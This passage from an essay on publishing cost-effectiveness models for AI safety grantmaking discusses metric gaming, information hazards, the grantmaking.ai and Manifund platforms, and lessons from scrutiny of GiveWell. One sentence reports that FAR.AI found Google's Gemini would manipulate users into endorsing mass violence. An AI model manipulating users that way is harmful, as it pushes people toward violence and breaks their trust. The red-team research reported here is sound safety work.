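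Projects may also chase whatever the evaluator counts, which Abramovitch was slightly worried about. By his figures, promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a view of about 15 seconds, or about 33 views and 8 minutes per dollar. Under a ranking by views, a channel that gets 7 views per dollar could raise its score to 20 by doubling its budget and spending the extra money on advertising. Under a ranking by minutes, the same purchase would lower the score of any channel that gets more than 8 minutes per dollar. An evaluator can therefore reduce gaming by working out the cheapest way to cheat before choosing a metric. Keeping the model secret is a poor defence, because well-connected applicants learn what a funder likes anyway and only outsiders have to guess.

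Some true information does harm when it spreads, which writers on existential risk call an information hazard. Lloyd had this worry about his proposed database. Rozendal and colleagues argued that strategy research is less likely than direct action to do harm, because its recommendations are general and leave time to correct mistakes before anyone acts on them. This argument is less reassuring for intervention models, which are useful because they are specific. A model of a training course gives an opponent almost nothing, but a model of a lobbying campaign might list the legislators the campaigners hope to persuade and estimate how likely each is to change sides, which would help the campaign's opponents. The modeller can publish the total and leave out the names, but then people who know those legislators can't correct her guesses about them.

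Several of these objections are much weaker when a model compares types of intervention instead of named organisations.

| Objection | Ranking organisations | Comparing types of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism has a social cost | Applies fully | Mostly disappears |
| Large funders gain little by publishing | Applies | Applies, but they also risk less |
| Few donors respond | Applies | Applies more, since donors still have to find a group to fund |
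| People quote numbers without caveats | Applies, and may cost a group its funding | Applies |
| Projects chase the metric | Applies fully | Mostly disappears, since no group gets a score |
| Plans reach opponents | Applies if the model describes a group's plans | Applies only if the model is very specific |

For the most neglected work, it is hard to separate an estimate for an intervention from an estimate for the organisations doing it. Dickens found only three organisations drafting bills on existential risk, one of them mostly defunct. Any estimate for drafting bills is in effect an estimate for the other two, and their staff will read it that way.

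### What do people publish in late 2026?

The most ambitious new project is a public database of funding opportunities. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes it as a cross between GiveWell and Crunchbase, a directory of companies. It is mainly for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more to give who lack inside contacts. Each project's profile shows how much money it still needs, and reviewers publish their top picks with explanations.

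When a commenter asked about the downsides, Brooks said that poor reviews might steer money to harmful projects, public criticism might hurt people, and projects might game the platform or turn it into a popularity contest. He thought these problems were manageable and said that projects could ask to stay out of the database.

In April 2026, Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and funding decisions in the platform's first grant round would be public. By June, applications were now to be "mostly public", and funders could ask for access to private comments by reviewers and other funders (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Even people committed to openness apparently expect some of the most useful criticism to be private.

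The round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which rewards people for work that Chen thought few would do. One reader warned that reviewers might copy the first comments or defer to famous names, and suggested collecting each reviewer's views privately before showing them the discussion. Brooks had considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's scores but decided against it for this round, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

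Other sources give reasons for particular grants:

- Manifund shows why its regrantors, experts with budgets to give away, chose each project. Four of them gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. One explained that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, which is a claim about counterfactual impact that a modeller could use.
- Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, looks back at Manifund's past grants, including some that were not good fits.
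- Founders Pledge explains a $500,000 grant to a team at FAR.AI, a research organisation. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.
- Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommends organisations that readers can sort by mission, funding needed or his confidence in them. He warns that he had no time to investigate every application seriously.

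A donor can learn a lot from these explanations, but they don't show whether $500,000 for FAR.AI does more good than the same sum for Lightcone. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, can help donors judge neglectedness because it records where money has gone, but it doesn't estimate effects. In April 2026 a reader asked Chen whether Manifund had published any cost-effectiveness estimates. Chen named the video comparison and said nothing else was in preparation, though he knew that grantmaking.ai wanted to find people who could do such analysis at scale. grantmaking.ai's two announcements offer reviews and endorsements but no estimates of effect per dollar. Most of the comparative models that donors can open therefore still come from the Center for AI Safety and from individuals such as Dickens and Sempere.

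### What did scrutiny of GiveWell's models achieve?

GiveWell explained its thinking on a blog from the start, and anyone could open its spreadsheets and change the parameters. Abramovitch and Chen wanted to imitate this. GiveWell had also learned the value of such access in 2011, when it checked the calculation behind a deworming figure in the 2006 compendium that Ord used to compare health interventions. It found errors that had made one deworming treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it should have.

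Outside researchers later criticized GiveWell's own deworming model too. In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, objected that GiveWell had assumed the income gains from deworming would last for decades without shrinking. GiveWell agreed that it needed to make an adjustment, awarded the critics a prize and ran a contest that paid for more criticism.

Critics of the deworming model could examine follow-up data on people treated years earlier. A critic of an AI safety model can check its costs, viewing times and arithmetic, and readers have found large errors in the costs and viewing times. But for the chance that a law prevents a catastrophe, the critic has only her own guess to compare with the modeller's. Publication can therefore improve the early steps of such a model much more than the late ones, though it still lets readers see how much the result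 depends on the late steps.

### How to publish a model that people can correct

Modellers can address many of the objections in how they publish. They should label their guesses, because readers can't always spot them. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's models had to ask which inputs came from surveys of participants and which from the center's own views. Chen wants to go further and put the data in a database where anyone can suggest corrections, as on Wikipedia.

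Each input also needs a date, because inputs change. Less than a month after the video comparison appeared, Abramovitch reported that a new AI Species video was doing better than the *AI 2027* video, which had been one of the most successful in his data. Available funding also changes, so a project that was not worth funding when money was scarce may be worth funding after a stock-market listing makes more available.

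An estimate and its range should appear in the same sentence or table cell, so that people who copy one are likely to copy the other. For example, "Between 30 and 480 viewer-minutes per dollar, depending on which videos and costs count" is harder to misuse than a single number. That range roughly covers the disputed estimates for Miles's work, before any weighting for quality.

Finally, projects need a chance to reply. Trazzi complained that he had offered to help with the data and asked for a delay, and that Abramovitch and Chen had refused. Chen answered that together they had about a quarter of one person's working time for the project, so they preferred to publish often and correct mistakes in public. This saves the evaluators time, but many people who see the first version of a ranking never see the second. Sending each project its row of the spreadsheet a week before publication would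 take little time, and the evaluators could print any reply next to the figure.

Mowshowitz and grantmaking.ai both let projects withdraw from their lists. A right of reply is better than a right of removal, because if projects that expect poor scores can withdraw, the list will make the field look better than it is, and readers won't know which projects are missing.
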